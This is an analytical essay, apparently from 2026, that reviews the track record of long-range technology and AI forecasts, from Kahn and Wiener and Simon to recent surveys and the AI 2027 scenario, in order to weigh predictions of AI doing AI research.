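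Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that publishing the missing details could hurt Anthropic's business and help its competitors speed up their research. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

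## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Even if Anthropic published everything that METR saw, anyone who wanted to know when AI will do most AI research would still have to forecast it. Sceptics object that long-range technology forecasts have usually been wrong, often citing a few famous blunders. These examples prove little, since believers can list a few famous successes. Several researchers have produced better evidence by scoring whole collections of old forecasts.

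### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge graded every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45% met that standard.

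The judges gave high grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst grades to mining with nuclear explosives, cheap missile defence and human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener had listed hibernation twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than 50%. He attributes the success in computing to long, steady trends. Chips kept getting more capable and cheaper, so more people could experiment with them, and this helped to keep the trend going. The economist John Kay, writing about the same book, similarly observed that projecting the pace of 1966 forwards would have greatly overestimated change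 in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

This supports forecasting AI by extending a measured trend. It is less helpful for forecasting an intelligence explosion, because people who expect one think the trend itself will steepen.

Kahn and Wiener got nearly half of their hundred main forecasts right, which is respectable for such an adventurous list, but they were overconfident and had expected to get nearly all of them right. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they might have meant something weaker, but a second list in the book makes that unlikely. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the main forecasts above 83%.

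### Checking forecasts by the hundred

One list by two authors is a small sample. In work for the US Department of Defense, analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked forecasts from many sources. They began with 310 forecasts whose outcomes they could verify, then extended the work in 2012 to 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

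Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they were based on numerical data rather than judgement, and when they had shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

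Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied much the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Among technology forecasts alone, 47 of 128 (37%) did.

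Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion. The 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for ten-year forecasts. But the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen, so the longer forecasts had an easier test.

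Some forecasts of military technology have scored much higher. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) puts their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. As in the other studies, accuracy varied by field, and Kott reports a large difference between forecasts about gathering and processing information and the others.

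Military technology may be easier to forecast. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A well-informed officer in 1995 could foresee much of what armies would have in 2020, because laboratories were already working on it and governments were likely to keep funding it. Nobody in 1995 could foresee self-improving AI in this way, though someone inside an AI company may be able to now.

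### Novelists and futurists

Most of those forecasts came from institutions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported on individuals in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to know whether a poor record was a good reason to ignore arguments about advanced AI. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and became famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

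Arb excluded fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or doubtful, using "doubtful" for ambiguous cases and near misses. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out the doubtful predictions, while the last column counts them all as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Doubtful | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with doubtful cases as misses |
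|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov made some impressive predictions in 1964. He said that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and book passages on their phone screens. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks Asimov did very well, Clarke fairly well and Heinlein badly. He would call their overall record "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and he points out that they were mostly guessing off the cuff. He thinks people who now spend thousands of hours on a forecast and state their probabilities should do at least as well.

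Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher conclusion a few months later. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to grade or had mostly made predictions for dates still to come. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything and rarely examined their past mistakes.

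Luu contrasts them with people who knew their subject in detail, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. But Luu picked these people because he remembered them as good forecasters, and Yegge mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead. The comparison fits the advice to learn a subject before making predictions about it, but isn't strong evidence for that advice.

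Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the grading. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, while Luu's figure of 7% comes from the same list that Diamandis cited. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true as false. The write-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*, calls him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Karnofsky reports that false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one among those Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019.

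Luu thinks Karnofsky judged the forecasts too generously. Luu counts near misses as misses, and he wouldn't call some of the passages that Arb marked "unambiguously right" predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would spoil sports betting. He also objects to the figures Karnofsky used for the 2019 predictions, which came from a report by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had added up all the volunteers' individual grades, although each volunteer had skipped different predictions. When Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

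Luu is mostly right on these points of scoring. He is also right that stating a probability doesn't help if a forecaster has guessed the number that matters most, as he says happened in a long report on AI that Karnofsky relies on. But strict scoring fails a detailed prediction if any part of it is wrong, so a forecaster who gets the direction right and the date wrong by two years scores no better than one who made the whole thing up. Karnofsky needs only the weaker conclusion that thoughtful people can sometimes see important changes coming, and even Luu's version of the figures for Asimov and Clarke is consistent with that.

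### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for a clear answer in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, but concluded, for seven reasons he lists, that we can't learn much from the old forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check, because nobody kept the right statistics. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is about right for someone who claimed 50% confidence but far too low for someone who claimed 90%.

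Perhaps the most serious problem is that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. A person can score 100% by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A survey of ordinary educated people at the time, or a simple extension of past trends, would have given a baseline, but these seldom exist. Fye et al. and Mullins both compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, and most forecasting methods did better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, doesn't find those comparisons convincing.

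His remaining reasons are that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, that hardly any study could isolate what made a forecast good, and that past exercises may not resemble the forecasts people need today. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids many of these faults. Muehlhauser found the decline in accuracy smaller than he had expected, and only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005. Even so, people often cite the study as proof that expert predictions become no better than chance within five years.

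Survivorship bias is another difficulty, in addition to Muehlhauser's seven. People remember and reprint forecasters who got something famously right, so a collection of surviving forecasts may look more accurate than the full set would. Karnofsky's choice of novelists reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since readers may have stayed loyal to writers whose predictions turned out well.

The judges also know what happened, which affects how they interpret old forecasts. For example, forecasters in the 1964 RAND report expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the American army had already introduced the bazooka in 1942. Mullins's team reasonably assumed that they were probably misreading the forecast. Knowing the outcome can also affect ratings on Arb's five-point scale of difficulty, because the top grade is for "prescient" predictions, and it is hard to give that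 grade to a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

### Early and late errors

Under Mullins's rule, a forecast fails if the event comes too soon as well as too late. So even if about a third of long-range technology forecasts succeed, as in Mullins's study, that rate doesn't show that self-improving AI will probably take much longer than 20 years if experts expect it in 20.

Wilbur Wright, one of the best-informed people in the world on flight, admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Asimov made a similar mistake in fiction. According to The Big Issue, his story in which nobody would ever conquer Everest appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

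Kurzweil made the opposite mistake. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. According to Luu, life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about 0.2 years a year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, about 18 years later than he first predicted.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for the long-range forecasts she studied. These results don't quite show that the errors balance, because both studies measure error as the gap between the forecast date and the actual date. That measure leaves out events that haven't happened, such as human hibernation. When these are included, forecasters have more often been too optimistic, as Kahn and Wiener were.

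Scattered errors in past forecasts are a reason to be less certain of a predicted date, and habitual optimism is a reason to move the date later. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, recommends broad confidence intervals for the timing of innovations. Sceptics tend to overlook that broader intervals raise the chance of an early arrival as well as a late one.

Some made-up figures show the size of the effect. They start with a forecaster who confidently expects a machine in about 20 years. (The calculation uses a log-normal distribution, in which half the expected time is as likely an error as double.)

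| Forecast | Range with a two-in-three chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 40 years, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, confident | 14 to 28 years | 2% | 2% |
| 20 years, much less confident | 7 to 54 years | 24% | 24% |
| 40 years, much less confident | 15 to 109 years | 8% | 50% |
| The same, with a 30% chance of never | 15 to 109 years, if at all | 6% | 65% |

The bottom row doubles the expected time and allows a good chance that the machine never arrives, yet the chance of seeing it within ten years is still more than twice what the confident forecaster believed. A sceptic could bring that chance back down by assuming an expected time of 80 years, which puts it at just under 2% even without the possibility that the machine never arrives. Justifying that assumption would take evidence that forecasters are typically wrong by a factor of four in one direction, and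 the scoring studies don't contain it.

A confident prediction that a machine able to invent its successor will not arrive this century is also a long-range forecast. Anyone who thinks such forecasts are unreliable has about as much reason to doubt this one as any other.

### Claims that begin with "if"

A poor forecasting record is mainly a reason to doubt predictions with dates, such as "AI will do all AI research by 2035", because those are the sort that these researchers scored. The claim that progress will speed up if a machine can do AI research has no date, and it could be true whether the machine arrives next year or in 2150. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but that doesn't affect what such a machine could do.

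The scoring studies barely test conditional claims, and Mullins's rules excluded causal forecasts altogether. These studies therefore don't show how reliable such claims are.

A forecast can be right about a technology and wrong about its effects. In 1998 Dixon predicted that telephone lines would become much cheaper and that homes would therefore have many of them by 2005. According to Luu, he was roughly right about the price but wrong about the homes, even though he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly. Similarly, an AI could become an excellent researcher, as predicted, but progress might still not accelerate because the lab had too few chips for its experiments.

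Sceptics can argue, more persuasively than by citing hit rates, that predictions of radical change fail more often than predictions that life will go on much as before, and that an intelligence explosion is about as radical as a prediction can be. Luu's essay supports this. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. He was a little lucky to win his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, since Britain left a month into that year. Kurzweil's correct predictions also tended to be undramatic, such as that no great economic collapse would stop growth.

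Arb's results are less clear for the predictions it rated as harder, which went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed. Heinlein got only 1 of 17 right. Asimov got 10 of 21 and Clarke 14 of 24, both slightly better than their overall rates. The three together got 40% of the hard predictions right, compared with 44% of all their predictions. The gap is surprisingly small, but the difficulty ratings probably make the successes look more impressive than they were.

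It is also unclear which forecast about AI assumes continuity. Computing has changed so fast for so long that extending its trends leads to radical results, and anyone who expected things to stay the same would have done badly. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said, for example, that there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. The sceptic's rule works better against the claim that AI progress will accelerate without limit than against the claim that it will continue at its recent pace. A few more years at that pace could produce machines that do most AI research.

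The sceptic can also complain that a conditional claim may never be tested. If AI writes most of a lab's code and progress doesn't take off, a supporter can reply that the AI was not yet good enough at choosing experiments. If it later becomes good at that, the supporter can name another missing ability, and keep doing so for decades. This is a fair criticism of much writing on the subject, including Good's original passage, which has no measurable condition.

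Supporters can answer it by saying in advance how capable the AI has to be and how soon the acceleration should follow. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold that is specific enough to use, at which each extra point on the ECI adds about 15% to a lab's research effort. If a lab passed that threshold, kept its staff and chips constant, and its progress still slowed over the next few generations of models, the calculation would have been wrong. But a lab is unlikely to hold its staff and chips constant while its rivals expand, so for now the test would have to rely on estimates of how much staff and chips each contributed.

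## Forecasts of AI, from 1957 to 2026

The early record of AI forecasts is bad. In November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that computers would do four remarkable things within ten years. He and Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs, published the list in 1958.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Missed |
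| Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell | Critics accept that a computer's music has considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell | Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |
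| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–78 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–30 | Still open |

None of the forecasts in the table came true on time, but two came true about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and this proof arguably meets the forecast about a theorem.

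Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made his forecast in an interview with *Life* magazine, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. In the printed version, the machine would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon have incalculable powers. This forecast repeats Good's argument and adds a date. That date passed without anyone building the first machine, so the forecast failed before anyone could test the part about self-improvement.

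Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Machines now solve mathematical problems that no person had solved, but he meant intelligence in general, so his forecast is still unfulfilled in 2026.

People remember these forecasts partly because they were so wrong. Most researchers of the time were more careful. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Hardly anyone expected it within ten years, and the rest split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and longer.

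### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a much larger collection of 257 public predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012. Two researchers had gathered them for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year.

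More than a third of the 95 predictions placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, which only partly fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The collection includes only public predictions. Someone who expects AI in eighty years has little reason to write about it, so published predictions probably cluster more than opinions do.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed. Sceptics often cited the comparison with non-experts as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of their field's future.

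That comparison rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about how each person had reached the prediction. The entry "expert authority" in that column covered experts who relied only on their own intuition, but also non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who used a model or an argument had been counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

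Grace's team sorted the predictors by occupation and found that people working specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show that they knew more, because people who think it is close are more likely to choose to work on it. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years did not depend on the faulty column.

### How the surveys moved

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people who would not have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports answers they collected in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

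AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks them when machines could, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The thirteen-year shift in a single year suggests that the forecasts were not accurate to within a decade.

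The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked other researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave even odds of this by 2116. The date for every task was 69 years earlier. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so no one could consistently give both answers.

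Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests) and members of the public. The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in the spring of 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen is included, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

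Experts have therefore hardly changed their central date since 2012, despite everything that has happened. They could be right, since nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet. But the same people also made forecasts only a year or two ahead, and those dates have now passed.

### From too early to too late

Simon expected too much of the next ten years, but more recent forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. In an early example from 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, but they took only nineteen.

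In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, make predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall and much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain their underestimate of AI.

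Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of them had come through a newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table combines results from these reviews and the panel.

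| Forecasters | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
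| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | 33% within weeks |
| Superforecasters | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

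Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. The researchers in the first row were off by 28 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

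The programming result is less solid than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, of which the winning model solved five, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. Still, 33% was the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. In a survey the following spring, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already announced a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes.

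Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one, in case the change did not last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many tests, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so low scores can climb suddenly.

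Todd's title is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench, so people who already expected fast progress predicted 2025 benchmark results well. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters mainly underestimated what models can do and how much people will pay for them.

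### What company leaders predicted

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks what it describes as the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold had come true. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

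Five forecasts are too few for a meaningful percentage, and a site that collects attention-grabbing predictions will mostly contain extreme ones. Still, these forecasts are a reminder that panels answering numerical questions and executives talking to journalists have erred in different directions.

Todd suggests reading company leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this correction. In March 2025 he said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and fourteen months later Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. But Anthropic is only one company, and it sells a coding tool, so even the corrected forecast was too early for the software industry as a whole.

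### AI 2027 against events

The most detailed forecast of self-improvement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The team included many numbers so that people could check them.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They revised this to about 75% in July. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

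| Milestone | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | about April 2027 | about November 2026 |

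The bottom row matters most for self-improvement but is the least certain. It comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The low end of METR's range would put it well behind. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed AI's contribution to research among the things running late.

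The team's own forecasts have moved in both directions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave central dates of 2027 or 2028 for an AI that codes better than the best engineers, though one of its ranges ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. By December 2025, the central date for full automation of coding was three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributed this mainly to improvements in the team's model of how AI speeds up research, not to new evidence. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his date was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, with Lifland giving a one in ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

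In November the whole team revised its forecasts again. It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The team defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder than automating coding, but the team expects it sooner than Lifland, three months earlier, had expected coding to be automated.

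These changes can reasonably be read both as honest responses to evidence and as a sign that the method can produce almost any date. The team's August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. When METR reported one, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched it, which gave a central date of February 2027. But such an unlikely result may mean the model is wrong, in which case the few matching histories are a poor guide to what comes next. The team acknowledges that it doesn't yet know where the model went wrong.

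They also extrapolated several simpler trends, including staff reports of uplift and the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. These gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the trends describe one company during about the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that year was unusual, all the dates will be wrong.

### Judgements about self-improvement itself

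Forecasts of benchmark scores don't say whether AI research will feed on itself. A few studies have asked researchers about that directly.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and those at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

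The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations from earlier participants. Researchers at companies and universities may be split partly because those at companies see stronger models and better data, and partly because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies.

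Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. If the first group is right, outsiders will find it harder to score forecasts of self-improvement when the forecast dates arrive.

A CSET workshop in July 2025 also ended without agreement on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and CSET warned that new data might not settle the argument. That warning has proved partly right. METR's November report changed many people's minds, including the *AI 2027* team's, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff had not expected to find much acceleration. But someone who thinks chips are the bottleneck can accept that progress has doubled and attribute much of it to Anthropic's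 extra chips.

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean that progress had tripled its pace. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a lab uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

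Eight experts gave a median chance of acceleration of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. The small change in the experts' median is odd, since such an AI should make acceleration more likely. Some experts may already have expected such an AI, but with only eight people, the median can also barely change while individual answers change a lot.

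The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

Company insiders are more confident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. This isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 20%, because an AI might build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, for instance if the lab were short of chips. Clark has more information than most of the people surveyed, and a large financial interest in his company's success.

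ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September the company announced the step before that, a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI met the deadline it had set a year earlier, judged by its own definition of an intern.

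### Two good years and the next twenty

People who expected fast AI progress have been mostly right over the past two years, but success with short-range forecasts is weak evidence that their longer-range forecasts deserve the same trust.

Forecasters can agree about next year even if they disagree completely about the long run. For example, a person may expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think that benchmarks don't measure most of what makes a good researcher. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

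A small disagreement about a trend also takes a long time to show. Suppose two people agree that some measure of AI doubles in five months. One expects that to continue, while the other expects each doubling to take 10% longer than the one before. After a year the first expects growth of 5.3 times and the second 4.8 times, and most tests are too noisy to tell these apart. After twenty years the first expects 48 doublings and the second 18, so their forecasts differ by a factor of about 800 million.

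The recent results are also too closely related to count as dozens of independent successes. Scores in coding and mathematics and the revenue of AI companies rose together, faster than expected, probably for the same few reasons, including better training methods and very large purchases of chips. Someone who correctly guessed that these would continue for two years could get ten questions right with one insight. Over twenty years, however, money or electricity might run out, or somebody might invent a new method.

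Computer chess had early successes too. In 1967, the year by which Simon and Newell had expected a computer champion, an MIT program called Mac Hack was playing in tournaments against people. Programs kept improving, but they took another thirty years to reach champion level.

Few longer forecasts from the current period are available to check. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo assesses an essay about the coming five years that he wrote in August 2021, well before ChatGPT. People often praise the essay for anticipating large training runs and restrictions on chip exports. A five-year forecast is a much better test than a one-year forecast, but this is a single essay, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because it turned out well.

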